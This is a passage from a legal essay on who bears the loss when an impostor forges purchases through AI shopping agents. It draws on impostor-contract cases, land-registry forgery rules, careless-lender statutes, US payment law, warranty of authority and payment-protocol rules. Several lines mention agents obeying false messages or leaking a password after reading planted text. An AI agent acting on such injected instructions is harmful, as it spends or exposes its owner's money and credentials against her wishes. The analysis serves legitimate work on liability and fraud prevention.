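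The middle rule runs into a different difficulty when the impostor sends a false message to Ana's own agent. Ben then deals only with Ana's real agent, while the agent dealt with the impostor and failed to recognise him. The rule therefore points towards Ana, or the company that runs the agent, bearing the loss. Cleo is also worse off, because Ben made no contract with the impostor, not even a voidable one. The impostor collected a parcel meant for Ana, and Lord Millett accepted that somebody who intercepts another person's dealings does not acquire a contract by doing so.

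### Deferred indefeasibility

Land law reaches the middle rule by starting with an owner who has lost a registered title to a forgery, rather than a seller who wants goods back from a later buyer. Under deferred indefeasibility, that owner can recover the land from the first innocent person to register but not from the next, so the rule would have protected Mr Walker but not the Radomskis.

The rule goes back to *Gibbs v Messer*, an 1891 Privy Council decision on appeal from Victoria, Australia. A solicitor named Cresswell, who had charge of Mrs Messer's certificate of title, forged a transfer of her land to "Hugh Cameron", a man he had made up. Once the register listed Cameron as owner, Cresswell mortgaged the land in Cameron's name to a couple called McIntyre for £3,000. The Privy Council restored Mrs Messer's title free of the mortgage. *The Duel Between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility*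 (1999) quotes Lord Watson's reason, which was that people who deal with a forger using the registered owner's name "do not transact on the faith of the register". Such people could not get a valid title themselves, but they could pass one to a later buyer who paid in good faith.

Sir Owen Dixon, a judge of the High Court of Australia, developed the argument in *Clements v Ellis* (1934). Mr Clements bought land that was subject to a mortgage. The estate agent was supposed to pay off the mortgage out of the price, but kept the money and forged proof that the lender had been repaid. The register still showed the mortgage when Mr Clements agreed to buy. Dixon thought the only justification for destroying a registered right was to protect people who relied on what the register already showed, and Mr Clements had relied on a change he expected somebody to make. Ben does the same in case 2 when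 he pays for a domain name that the register still lists as Ana's.

The High Court divided equally, so the lender kept its mortgage, and Dixon's view prevailed in Australia for about thirty years until *Frazer v Walker* established immediate indefeasibility. A judge in Victoria revived the older rule in 1991, in a case where a rogue had promised to invest a couple's money at thirty per cent and then forged their signatures on a mortgage. Within two years, other judges of the same court had refused to follow him.

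Ontario kept the older rule. In *Lawrence v Maple Trust* (2007), an impostor posing as Susan Lawrence sold her Toronto house to a man calling himself Thomas Wright, who borrowed about C$290,000 from Maple Trust against it. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that the mortgage did not bind her. ABlawg's *Introducing Conditional Immediate Indefeasibility*, a commentary from the University of Calgary's law faculty, summarises how the court distinguished the original owner, the intermediate owner who dealt with the fraudster, and the deferred owner who bought from the intermediate owner. The intermediate owner bears the loss because that person "had an opportunity to investigate the transaction and avoid the fraud". The intermediate owner has to be innocent, so a fraudster can't clear the title by passing it through an accomplice such as Wright. Maple Trust was the first innocent party, so it took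 the loss.

The decision depended on section 155 of Ontario's Land Titles Act, which keeps a fraudulent transfer void even after registration. Alberta's statute has no similar provision. Much of the disagreement between countries therefore comes from differences in their statutes rather than from a judgment about which innocent party deserves protection.

Malaysia is the exception, because its highest court read the same statute in opposite ways within ten years. In *Adorna Properties v Boonsom Boonyanit* (2000), an impostor had sold a Thai woman's land in Penang to an unsuspecting company. Section 340 of the National Land Code lets the old owner defeat a title obtained by forgery, but it also protects good-faith buyers. The Federal Court applied that protection to the company, which had bought directly from the impostor, and let it keep the land.

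In *Tan Ying Hong v Tan Sian San* (2010), the same court overruled this decision. Somebody had used a forged power of attorney, a document that lets one person act for another, to mortgage Tan Ying Hong's land to a bank to secure a company's loans of RM300,000. He learned of it when the bank demanded payment. The court held that the protection for good-faith buyers didn't cover the first party to acquire an interest through a forgery, only later ones, so the bank's mortgages failed. The chief justice added that it was well known that dishonest people had used the earlier decision to transfer land to themselves.

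*Tan Ying Hong* is the land case closest to that of an AI agent with forged authority. The bank knew it was dealing with a go-between and relied on a document that supposedly came from the owner, Mr Tan. It could have contacted him but didn't. Before paying €30,000 for a domain name, Ben could contact Ana at the address on her existing website instead of the one the agent supplied.

This rule protects Ana only until the next innocent buyer. Land often goes years between sales, which gives the owner time to discover a forgery. If Ben's AI agent resells the domain name to Cleo's agent a few minutes after buying it, Ana could lose her right to recover it before she has read the email about the first transfer. A rule borrowed from land law would need a waiting period before a later buyer became safe.

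### Can an automated seller be expected to check?

The jeweller could look at his customer and the sisters could walk to the post office, but a shop that sells to thousands of people through software can't question each of them. Solicitors Journal's *The internet is governed by appearance not reality* notes that further identity checks usually mean manual work, higher costs and possibly lost business. One check it describes, asking customers for personal details that only they should know, works less well when an AI agent places the order, because an impostor who controls Ana's account may have an agent that can look up the answers.

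But the finance company in *Shogun* was already selling this way in 1996. It never met its customers, and Chandler and Devenney report that it automatically accepted anyone with a satisfactory credit score. Lord Justice Sedley, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, called its checks "cavalier". Kwiatkowski thought they were standard for the industry. Chandler and Devenney observe that the judges impressed by the company's procedures found in its favour, while those who ignored or criticised the procedures found for Mr Hudson.

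A business that sells at this scale also decides how much checking to do. Ben can set the order value above which his software stops and asks for more proof, refuse new delivery addresses for expensive goods, or accept only agent providers he trusts. AP2 already lets him send an order back so that Ana has to approve it herself. He can catch a €4,000 camera order going to an address Ana has never used without questioning thousands of customers. If he decides that the delay would cost him more in sales than the fraud costs him in stock, that is a reasonable business decision, but he keeps the savings, so it is fair that he also bears the resulting losses.

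The reply is much weaker when no available check would have exposed the impostor, as when the impostor has deceived Ana's genuine agent or controls the device on which she gives her approvals. Ben could still have refused all orders from software, but on that ground he would bear the loss for accepting such orders at all rather than for missing a chance to detect this one.

It also matters whether the person on the other side is a business. The sisters in *Ingram* were selling one car, and Mr Lewis was a student. If Ben in case 2 is a private person buying the only domain name he will ever own, he relies on whatever checks the marketplace provides and has no other sales over which to spread a €30,000 loss. The argument that the seller sets its own checks then applies to the marketplace, which the middle rule leaves out because it was never a party to the deal.

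Since 2008, Alberta's Land Titles Act has protected a buyer or lender who dealt with a fraudster only if they made "all reasonable efforts" to confirm that the other person was the registered owner. ABlawg doubts that the change is effective, because the legislature left in place other sections that protect registered buyers without that condition. In 2012, New Zealand's Law Commission drafted a more detailed duty for lenders, with standards for checking a borrower's identity and a requirement to keep the records for ten years.

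ABlawg also describes a fraud that would pass Alberta's test. A forger transfers the land to himself, then borrows against it. A lender that carefully checks who the registered owner is will find the forger's name. If an impostor had enrolled as Ana with a provider Ben trusted, Ben's most careful check on the agent would likewise confirm that it was registered to Ana.

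## The view that the careless party pays

Alberta's requirement of "all reasonable efforts" makes the result depend on how careful someone was. On this view, the same test should decide whether Ana or Ben bears the loss from a forged order.

The other answers can make one person pay for another's carelessness. Suppose Ana gives her password to everyone in her office and one of them orders the cameras. If an impersonated owner is never bound, Ben bears the loss. Now suppose Ana has been careful, but Ben doesn't notice that an order for €4,000 worth of cameras is ten times her usual size, and he ships it to an address she has never used. If a deal that passed the agreed checks stands, Ana bears the loss. Neither of them commits fraud in either example, but in each, only one of them could easily have prevented it.

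A fault rule also gives both of them a reason to take care, because each can avoid the loss by taking sensible precautions.

### The economic argument

The American law scholar Guido Calabresi gave this reasoning its best-known form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the losses it prevents. The US judge Learned Hand had similarly defined carelessness in 1947 as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent.

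If a legislature decides that merchants can usually prevent the loss at the lowest cost, it can make them pay every time, without asking whether a particular merchant was careless. A fault rule, by contrast, requires somebody to examine each case.

Harold Weinberg applied the economic argument to later buyers in *Sales Law, Economics, and the Negotiability of Goods* (1980). A seller who hands goods to a crook can usually prevent the fraud more cheaply than the person who buys the goods next, so it makes sense for American law to protect the later buyer. However, Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott pointed out in *Rethinking the Laws of Good Faith Purchase* (2011) that an owner takes the best care of her goods only if she stands to lose them, and a buyer investigates properly only if he stands to lose what he bought, but they can't both bear the whole loss. A fault rule partly solves this, since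 each faces the whole loss if they are the careless party.

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin's *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987) is the main work on payments. They wanted rules that spread losses, reduce them, and cost little to apply. Reducing losses includes inventing better precautions. There is a reason to put more of the loss on the bank, because it can redesign its payment system while a customer can only look after a card.

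### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI agents place one million orders of €100 each and 0.2% of the orders are forged. That makes 2,000 forged orders and a loss of €200,000. The table shows what each of the three possible checks would achieve on its own.

| Check | Cost | Loss prevented | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent provider verifies instructions | €30,000 | 70%, or €140,000 | Gain of €110,000 |
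| The merchant screens orders | €50,000 | 40%, or €80,000 | Gain of €30,000 |
| The owner approves every order | €250,000 in time | 80%, or €160,000 | Net cost of €90,000 |

Requiring the owner's approval stops the most fraud, but it is the only check not worth having, because owners also spend time approving 998,000 genuine orders. The provider can avoid the loss at the lowest cost.

The merchant's check is not worth adding once the provider has done its own, although it looks worthwhile in the table. The provider's check leaves €60,000 of losses. If the merchant's check stops 40% of those, it prevents €24,000 of losses but costs €50,000, a net loss of €26,000. It would pay for itself only if it prevented more than €50,000 of the remaining €60,000, which would require the two checks to catch almost entirely different frauds.

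This makes fault harder to judge. A merchant who doesn't screen €100 orders is careless only if the provider isn't checking them, so Ben would need to know what the provider does. Nobody was careless about the €60,000 that gets past the provider's check, so a fault rule needs a default from one of the other answers to decide who bears that loss.

The result also changes with the size of the order. The checks cost 3, 5 and 25 cents per order. If a €4,000 order is just as likely to be forged, the merchant's check prevents an expected loss of about 96 cents even after the provider's check, and the owner's approval then prevents another €1.15. On Ana's camera order, all three checks are worth doing, and Ben would be careless to skip his.

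### Lenders who must check identity

Since 2005, section 11A of Queensland's *Land Title Act 1994* has required a lender to take "reasonable steps" before registering a mortgage to ensure that the person who signs it is the registered owner. Section 11B puts a similar duty on anyone who later takes over the mortgage. Under section 185(1A), a lender who failed to take those steps loses the protection of indefeasibility if the person who signed wasn't the owner. A careful lender deceived by a forgery keeps the mortgage. Skead and Carruthers call this a hybrid form of deferred indefeasibility, and add that a careless lender can't claim compensation from the state either.

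New South Wales followed in 2011 and Victoria in 2014, but their land registries have discretion. Under section 56C of New South Wales' *Real Property Act 1900*, the Registrar-General may cancel a mortgage that involved fraud against the owner if the lender skipped the checks or had "actual or constructive notice" of the impersonation. Constructive notice covers what a lender would have learned from reasonable inquiries. The Victorian registrar has a similar power. Land Victoria's *Customer Information Bulletin* (2014) explains that Victoria also limits what a careful lender can collect on a forged mortgage to the sum lent plus interest at a benchmark bank rate, so the owner doesn't have to pay whatever rate the forger agreed to.

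The Queensland rule first reached a court in *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Perrin* (2011). A husband had borrowed more than A$10 million and forged his wife's signature on mortgages over the family home, which she alone owned. Backstrom (2011) reports in *Forged Mortgages and Queensland's Careless Mortgagee Exception to Indefeasibility* that the bank conceded it had not taken reasonable steps to identify her. It argued that she should pay half the debt anyway, because she contributed to the fraud by letting a solicitor release the certificate of title.

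The judge refused because the husband had no authority to take the certificate, and the court's power to make a "just" order didn't allow it to burden her land without any legal basis. The duty therefore falls only on the lender, which loses its security if it is careless, while the statute imposes no matching penalty on the owner. Backstrom describes the lender as the person "most able to avoid" a forgery, which is the cheapest-avoider argument applied to a whole class of cases. The lender can meet the person who signs, while the owner often doesn't know there is anything to sign.

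In a later Victorian case, *C & F Nominees v Karbotli* (2020), a lender made an A$800,000 loan secured on Ms Issa's house. She said that her son had forged her signature. The lender had copies of her passport and other documents, and a solicitor's certificate that the mortgage had been explained to her. Lander & Rogers' *Are you taking reasonable steps to verify identity?* reports that the judge found this inadequate. The documents proved that Ms Issa existed and owned the house, but not that she was the person who signed. Comparing the signer with the documents was an "indispensable link in the process".

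Ben is in much the same position as that lender when he verifies an AP2 mandate, because he never sees Ana approve it. If a court applied the *Karbotli* reasoning to him, he would need evidence from the provider linking Ana to this particular approval.

Alberta's test is in section 170 of its statute. On ABlawg's reading, a buyer who lost a house under that section for not checking would probably get nothing from the public assurance fund. ABlawg also describes a gap between the section, which requires a buyer to confirm who is on the other side, and the Law Society's rules, which tell lawyers to verify their own clients. Agentic commerce has the same gap, because the provider identifies its own customer while Ben needs to know who somebody else's customer is.

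Other Australian jurisdictions have no careless-lender rule. In *A law for modern times*, Carruthers and Skead (2017) argue that this leaves the effect of a forged mortgage uncertain when an honest lender didn't check, and that every jurisdiction should adopt such a rule.

### American rules on cheques and business payments

Under American cheque law, the carelessness of both sides matters. Section 3-404 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies when an impostor persuades somebody to write a cheque by posing as the payee, or as someone authorised to act for the payee. If a bank pays the cheque in good faith, the person who wrote it normally bears the loss. But subsection (d), as published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2023*, allows that person to recover from a bank that failed to exercise ordinary care, to the extent that the failure contributed to the loss.

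Under section 3-406, somebody whose carelessness substantially contributed to a forged signature can't rely on the forgery against a bank that paid in good faith. The official comment gives the example of an employer who keeps blank cheques and a rubber stamp of his signature in an unlocked drawer. An unprotected signing key on an office laptop would be a close modern equivalent. The German court that decided the eBay case refused to hold an account holder to a contract merely because she had guarded her login badly, so the two legal systems treat this kind of carelessness differently.

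If the bank was careless too, a court can divide the loss. According to the comment that the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the code, an earlier version of section 3-406 had no provision for comparing the parties' carelessness.

Wire transfers and other business payments come under Article 4A. As Goodwin explains, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and a payment that passes it generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. Under section 4A-202, a court decides whether the procedure was reasonable by looking at such things as the customer's usual payments and the alternatives the bank offered. Two decisions by US federal appeals courts show how this can turn into an inquiry into care:

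- In *Patco Construction v People's United Bank* (2012), the bank had set its system to ask security questions on nearly every payment, which gave malware more chances to record the answers. Nobody at the bank acted when its own software rated the fraudulent payments as high risk. The court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable.
- In *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer had declined an option that required two employees to approve each payment. It bore a loss of $440,000.

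Under Section 4A-203, a customer can avoid the loss even if the bank's procedure was reasonable. The customer must prove that the fraud was not committed by someone it had entrusted with payments, or by someone who had got into its systems or obtained the security details from a source it controlled. The customer's fault is irrelevant, so a company with excellent security still bears the loss if a thief copies the key from its server. The section allocates the loss by where the leak occurred, which is usually easier to establish than carelessness but can be harsh on a firm whose AI agent gives away a password after reading planted text. Article 4A doesn't cover the consumer transfers that Regulation E protects, so it would affect Ana only if she were running a business.

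### Lord Devlin's proposal to divide the loss

English judges have no such power to divide a loss between Ben and Cleo. One of them gets the cameras, and the other has only a claim against an impostor who has vanished. In *Ingram v Little*, the case of the sisters who sold their car, Lord Justice Devlin argued that the two innocent parties should share the loss in whatever proportion was just. They would split it equally if it was pure misfortune, but a party whose fault or imprudence had contributed to it would bear all or most of it. He wanted Parliament to consider a statute allowing this, as it had already done for accidents where both sides were careless.

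In case 3, the impostor gave Cleo cameras worth €4,000 and took €2,500 from her. If Ben gets the cameras back, she loses €2,500. If she keeps them, he loses €4,000 and she has a bargain. A court could divide the loss equally by returning the cameras to Ben and ordering him to pay Cleo €1,250. If she should have been suspicious of the price, the court could order him to pay her less.

The Law Reform Committee rejected the idea in its 1966 report. It thought rules about who owns goods need to be certain, and that giving judges wide discretion would make results hard to predict. Goods may also pass through several hands. If Cleo had sold the cameras to a dealer and the dealer to a student, the court would have to weigh the conduct of four people and might not be able to find all of them.

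Long chains are a real problem, but the Uniform Commercial Code weakens the argument about certainty. American courts have been able to divide cheque losses by comparative fault since states adopted the revised rules in the 1990s. But those disputes usually involve banks and businesses, which have records, lawyers and losses large enough to justify the effort.

### What software can know

A fault rule needs somebody whose care or knowledge a court can judge, but software may now handle both sides of a sale. Land cases show how the law treats the knowledge of human agents. In *Hilton v Gray*, a 2007 Queensland case, a lender's solicitors had not followed their own procedures for checking identity. A lender can lose its title if its agent was dishonest, so the solicitors' state of mind mattered. Skead and Carruthers report that the judge thought the solicitors might have been careless but had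 not been dishonest. The transactions predated the new duty on lenders, so the lender did not lose its protection through carelessness alone.

In the 1969 Australian case *Schultz v Corwill Properties*, the judge explained that the law presumes an agent passes on everything it learns about the transaction. If that applied to Ben's software, the law would treat him as knowing whatever it had recorded about an order, including a failed login or an address that Ana had never used. That would go too far, because the presumption depends on a clerk being able to notice something odd and tell the boss. Software may record thousands of details about each order without anybody deciding which ones matter.

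Singapore's Court of Appeal considered how to assess knowledge when software makes the trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In 2017, a fault at the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange cut off its supply of outside price data. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if it lacked data, about 250 times the market price. The exchange's system sold other customers' bitcoin to B2C2 at roughly that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it.

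Because the software always gave the same output for the same input, the majority of the court considered what its programmer knew or believed from when he wrote it until the contract was made. He had not set the price in order to profit from somebody else's error, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

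The majority's test would rarely help Ana. The programmer of Ben's checkout wrote it before her order existed and knew nothing about her. The test is even harder to apply to an AI agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that led it to accept an order. The trial judge in *Quoine* recognised that the law might have to develop for software that could be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance's approach is easier to adapt, because a court can ask what a reasonable merchant would have concluded from the records in Ben's system.

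Carelessness is easier than knowledge to apply to software, since a court doesn't need to find a state of mind. Under section 3-103 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that processes cheques automatically isn't careless merely because nobody looked at a particular cheque, as long as it followed its own procedures and they don't depart unreasonably from general banking practice. A court could similarly examine how Ben set up his checkout instead of why it accepted one order. The weakness of this test is that general practice may be poor, as some judges in *Shogun* thought the finance company's checks were.

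The same approach limits what a court can blame Ana for. If her agent obeys a false message, the mistake isn't hers. She might be careless if she turned off a warning or let anyone in a group chat instruct the agent. But if she accepted the provider's default settings, she did what most customers do, and it would be hard to say she should have known better than the company that designed them.

### Arguing about fault over a €100 order

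The main practical objection is the cost of finding out who was careless. In the worked example, 600 forged orders of €100 get past the provider's check. If deciding who was at fault costs €100 per order in staff time and fees, the disputes cost €60,000, as much as the remaining fraud and more than half of what the provider's check gained. Cooter and Rubin raised this concern about consumer payments and preferred clear rules that leave little to argue about. A fault rule also favours the party better able to argue its case. Ben may know exactly what his system recorded, while Ana may not know how the impostor got in.

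A legislature can turn reasonable care into a short list of steps. Queensland treats lenders as having taken reasonable steps if they follow the identity checks in the registrar's practice manual, and requires them to keep records for seven years. The outcome of a dispute can then depend only on whether the file contains the right documents. Software makes these records easier to keep, because it can log every check automatically. For orders under a certain value, a list might require the merchant to reject reused mandates and to ask for fresh approval before shipping to a new address, and a merchant whose log showed both steps would win without a hearing.

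In *Karbotli*, a lender that relied on a solicitor's certificate, which was not on the list, had to go to court to learn whether the certificate was good enough. Lists can also become outdated as fraud changes. Queensland's duty on lenders dates from 2005, but Bright Law's *Face-to-face verification of identity of mortgagors* reports that the state's guidelines required a face-to-face check only from March 2016, after a public inquiry into organised crime recommended it. A list for AI agents would need much more frequent revision, and until somebody revised it, a merchant who followed it would not be liable for a fraud that the whole trade knew about.

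## The view that the agent's provider should answer for its authority

On this view, the agent's provider should pay Ben his €4,000 because it told him the agent was acting for Ana, even if it honestly believed that. A merchant can follow every step on an official list and still ship cameras to an impostor. Ben and Ana may both have been careful, and the impostor has gone, but the provider is still in business.

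The provider decides how its agents recognise their owners, including which documents a new customer has to show, whether a display name is enough for an agent to obey a message, and which orders need fresh approval. Ana accepts those settings without seeing most of them. The provider also holds both the message that started the purchase and the order that Ben received. Merchants, meanwhile, may see less than they used to. Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* complains that the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, gives merchants only basic data about each purchase but still leaves them liable for fraud. Riskified sells fraud prevention to merchants, so it has a reason to emphasise this problem.

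The provider profits from the arrangement and can spread a loss over all its customers. In the worked example on carelessness, the provider's check was the cheapest, at 3 cents an order, but it still let through €60,000 of fraud across a million orders. Covering that fraud would cost the provider another 6 cents an order.

### The promise that an agent has authority

English law has made human agents pay in this position since *Collen v Wright* (1857). Wright, a land agent, signed a farm lease of twelve and a half years on behalf of the landowner, Gardner, honestly but wrongly believing that he had permission. The tenant, Collen, sued Gardner to enforce the lease and lost. Wright had died, so Collen then sued his executors and recovered his losses, including the cost of the failed case against Gardner. The court held that anyone who makes a deal as another person's agent promises the counterparty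 that they have that person's authority, a promise lawyers call a warranty of authority.

The agent is liable even if it acted honestly and could not have known the truth. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors were defending a man against a claim when, without their knowledge, he became legally insane, which ended their authority. They carried on with the case, and the Court of Appeal made them pay the costs this had wasted for the other side.

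A court tries to put the counterparty where it would have been if the promise had been true. If Ana had really ordered the cameras, Ben would have €4,000, so he can claim that amount. He would get less if Ana could not have paid, because an agent does not promise that the principal is solvent.

Other countries have similar rules with different limits. Under section 6.10 of the American Restatement, the promise doesn't arise if the agent tells the counterparty that it is giving none. Section 179 of the German Civil Code limits an honest representative's liability more than English law does, to what the counterparty lost by relying on the deal. The representative owes nothing if the counterparty should have known that the authority was missing.

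The promise also covers forged documents that an honest agent passes on. In *Starkey v The Bank of England* (House of Lords, 1903), Frederick Oliver had forged his co-owner Edgar's signature on powers of attorney for government stock. Starkey, a stockbroker, presented them to the Bank, which transferred the stock, later had to replace it, and recovered its loss from Starkey. Lord Halsbury dismissed as illogical the argument that the Bank could sue only if it had been trying to contract with Edgar. By the same reasoning, a credential provider or card network that relied on a forged mandate might, like Ben, have a claim.

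*Penn v Bristol and West* is closer to an ordinary sale. Mr Penn wanted to sell the home he owned jointly with his wife to an accomplice, Wilson, who would borrow the price. Mr Penn forged his wife's signature, and the solicitor believed he was acting for both spouses. The building society lent the money, but the house never changed hands because Mrs Penn had not agreed. The Law Gazette reported in 1995 that there was no hope of enforcing a judgment against Mr Penn or the buyer, so the lender recovered its loss from the solicitor's firm. The solicitor appealed and lost in 1997. Estates Gazette's *Penn v Bristol & West Building Society and others* records that he was liable even though he had never addressed his promise to the lender.

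Another 1997 judgment, *Bristol and West Building Society v Fancy and Jackson*, shows why the promise is useful. Mr Justice Chadwick thought that a lender's solicitor could accept a mortgage deed that looked regular without asking how the borrowers had signed it, because the lender had an "important safeguard" in the borrowers' solicitor's promise that they had authorised the mortgage. If the agent provider made Ben the same promise, he could ship without investigating Ana and rely on his claim against the provider instead.

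### Homes sold by people who did not own them

In *Penn* the solicitor had no instructions from Mrs Penn. The case is harder when somebody does give instructions but lies about who they are. *Promises about one's principal* (2016), an article from Gatehouse Chambers, a set of London barristers, gives the example of a solicitor who signs a contract to sell 1 The Mall for "Mr Bloggs", the registered owner. She might be promising that the real Mr Bloggs has authorised the sale, or only that her client calls himself Mr Bloggs. If the client is an impostor, only the second promise is true.

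In *P and P Property Ltd v Owen White and Catlin Llp* (2016), the High Court adopted the narrower version of the promise, holding that agents represent only that they have authority to act for another person, which they are in a special position to know. The Court of Appeal heard the case together with *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* in 2018. According to Taylor Wessing's *P&P Property Ltd v Owen White & Catlin LLP* (2018), a fraudster in each case posed as the owner of a registered London home and hired solicitors to sell it. A property company paid more than £1 million for each home, the money went to the fraudster, and the real owner kept the property.

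| Firm | Role | Outcome in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owen White & Catlin | Solicitors for the false seller in *P&P* | Liable for breach of trust and of an undertaking |
| Winkworth | Estate agent for the false seller in *P&P* | Not liable |
| Mary Monson Solicitors | Solicitors for the false seller in *Dreamvar* | Liable for breach of trust and of an undertaking |
| Mishcon de Reya | The buyer's own solicitors in *Dreamvar* | Liable for breach of trust |

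The breach of trust concerned the purchase money, which the solicitors held for the buyer until the sale went through. A sale by an impostor never goes through. Mondaq's *Solicitors as guarantors for conveyancing transactions* quotes Lord Justice Patten's conclusion that the sellers' solicitors had to account for "the entirety of the monies". Rosling King's *Dreamvar (UK) Limited v Mishcon de Reya* (2018) notes that this liability doesn't depend on negligence.

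When the sellers' solicitors arranged to complete the sales by post, they also undertook that they had the sellers' authority to receive the money. Patten held that this meant the authority of the real owners. He took the same broad view of the warranty of authority, so a solicitor who acts for a named owner promises that the owner is genuine. But a buyer has to prove that it relied on that promise, and these buyers won on the other two grounds.

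A court can excuse a trustee who has acted honestly and reasonably, as Mishcon de Reya had. According to CMS's *Solicitors’ PI*, the trial judge refused to excuse the firm because Dreamvar had no insurance and the loss was "disastrous" for it, while the firm's insurance would cover the whole loss. A majority in the Court of Appeal also refused.

The trust claim would rarely apply to an agent provider, because the provider doesn't usually hold the counterparty's money. It could apply to a marketplace that held Ben's €30,000 until Ana's domain name was transferred to him. The warranty and undertaking claims depend on what the firm said, so they are better models for a company that tells merchants whom its agents act for.

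### When software presents itself as Ana's agent

Since nobody can sue software, Ben has to show that the provider made the promise. He could argue, as *Agents Aren't Agents* does, that the provider is Ana's legal agent. Stanford Law School also considers this plausible and reports that some providers' terms of service already describe the provider as the customer's agent. A provider with such terms would struggle to deny that role if Ben sued.

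Merely presenting an agent is weak evidence of a promise that it has authority. Ben may learn nothing about the owner from a request that reaches his shop through a browser, and the estate agent in *P&P* was not liable even though it had presented a false seller. A signed mandate is much stronger evidence. In AP2's Trusted Agent Provider model, the provider signs with its own key, and according to AP2, merchants trust it to sign only after it has obtained the user's consent. That trust is pointless unless the signature means that the user really consented. In the alternative, the User Credential model, merchants rely on an outside issuer, such as a bank or wallet company, so the issuer is the more natural defendant.

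No court has ruled on an AI agent's forged mandate. The table applies the English cases to the main frauds.

| What the impostor did | What the provider told Ben | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled with the provider as Ana | Ana approved this order | The provider pays on the 2018 reading but not on the 2016 one |
| Took over Ana's real account | Ana approved this order | The provider pays, since Ana approved nothing |
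| Sent Ana's agent a false message, and the agent bought within limits she had signed | Ana approved these limits | The statement is true, but Ana is probably bound, so Ben doesn't need the claim |
| Copied Ana's own signing key | Nothing, if her mandates carry only her signature | Ben has no claim on the provider's word |

The warranty protects only the counterparty. If a register's rules leave Ana's domain name with Ben, she bears the loss, and the provider promised her nothing about its authority to sell. She could sue her own provider for breach of contract, but she has no contract with a provider that enrolled an impostor in her name. The warranty also leaves her unprotected if the agent spends her money and the payment can't be reversed. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency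 such as the dollar. It has no chargebacks, so Ben would keep the money and Ana would lose it.

### Companies that certify identities in the EU

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation covers a business much like the agent provider's. A trust service provider may issue a certificate that links a signing key to a named person, so that strangers can rely on the person's signature. Under Article 13, it must compensate anyone whom it harms, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet its duties under the regulation. If a trust service provider gave an impostor a certificate in Ana's name without checking, both Ana and Ben could sue.

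A public supervisor approves some certifiers as "qualified". These certifiers must verify a customer's identity before issuing a qualified certificate, and must have enough money or insurance to meet claims. The regulation presumes that a qualified certifier was at fault unless the certifier proves otherwise, whereas with other certifiers the person who suffered the loss has to prove fault.

This protects more people than a warranty of authority, but less fully. A qualified certifier that proves it did everything properly pays nothing, whereas the solicitor in *Penn* would have had to pay however careful he had been. A certifier can also limit its liability by restricting how customers may use a certificate, if it tells them in advance and outsiders can recognise the limit. If it marked a certificate as valid only for orders up to €1,000, for example, Ben would know that he had no cover for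 €4,000 worth of cameras.

An agent provider that signs its own mandates isn't clearly offering a trust service, so Article 13 may not apply to it. Legislators could extend the rule to such providers with little change, because enrolling somebody as Ana and certifying somebody as Ana involve the same identity check and the same risk.

### What card networks and AP2 require

Card networks have begun to control which agents can pay. FBT Gibbons reports that, as of April 2026, Visa's core rules expressly cover purchases by agents. These purchases must use the payment token issued for the purpose and meet the identity verification specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for agents. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol gives a merchant three signed items: proof that Visa has approved the agent, a link to a known customer, and a code computed from the payment details. Mastercard's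 public processing rules don't mention agents, which Mastercard handles through product programmes such as Agent Pay.

These conditions for taking part leave open who pays when an approved agent presents a forged order. FBT Gibbons considers that uncertain until networks and banks settle how their existing dispute categories apply, and it advises banks to specify who pays in their contracts with merchants, payment companies and AI platforms. The payment processor Worldpay writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that "No liability shift exists yet." The closest thing to one is American Express's April 2026 commitment to back its cardholders' purchases through registered agents, though there the network, rather than the agent's provider, vouches for the agent.

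AP2's first specification went further, at least on paper. It said responsibility should nearly always fall on a user, merchant or card issuer, and should reach the AI agent only if a "load bearing decision" by the agent was wrong. Its example was an impostor who takes over an agent account and buys things in a good customer's name. Since the software has no money, the responsibility could only fall on the company behind it. PayPal, which plans to use AP2, left this exception out when it told developers that accountability falls on the user, merchant or issuer "and not the agent".

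The specification also had a table of common disputes, introduced as an outline of how liability could be allocated. In the version current in January 2026, the table listed only evidence, which for an account takeover meant the login and signing records. AP2 described the table as "a helpful guide, not a binding contract", since each network sets its own rules. Version 0.2 drops the table and the principle, and puts dispute resolution outside its scope. Its overview still includes the unanswered question of whether the user, the developer, the merchant or the payment companies should answer for a fraudulent purchase. Version 0.2 therefore removes the only published industry text that pointed towards the provider in a takeover.

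### Shadow principals and a New York enforcement lawyer

Christina Lee gives a broader reason to hold developers responsible. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), she argues that they are "shadow principals" whose influence over an agent is persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete. She wants to adapt agency law to cover them, and The Regulatory Review reports that she would start with existing duties such as an agent's duty of loyalty.

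Lee's argument fits a shopping agent that quietly favours shops that pay its developer. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the same phrase for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims differ from the user's. A forged instruction is different, because the developer did not want the purchase and gained little from it. But the developer did decide, without Ana seeing, whose messages the agent would obey. If an impostor gets through because the agent trusts display names, the developer's hidden influence is part of the cause. If an impostor copies Ana's key, Lee's argument gives Ben little help.

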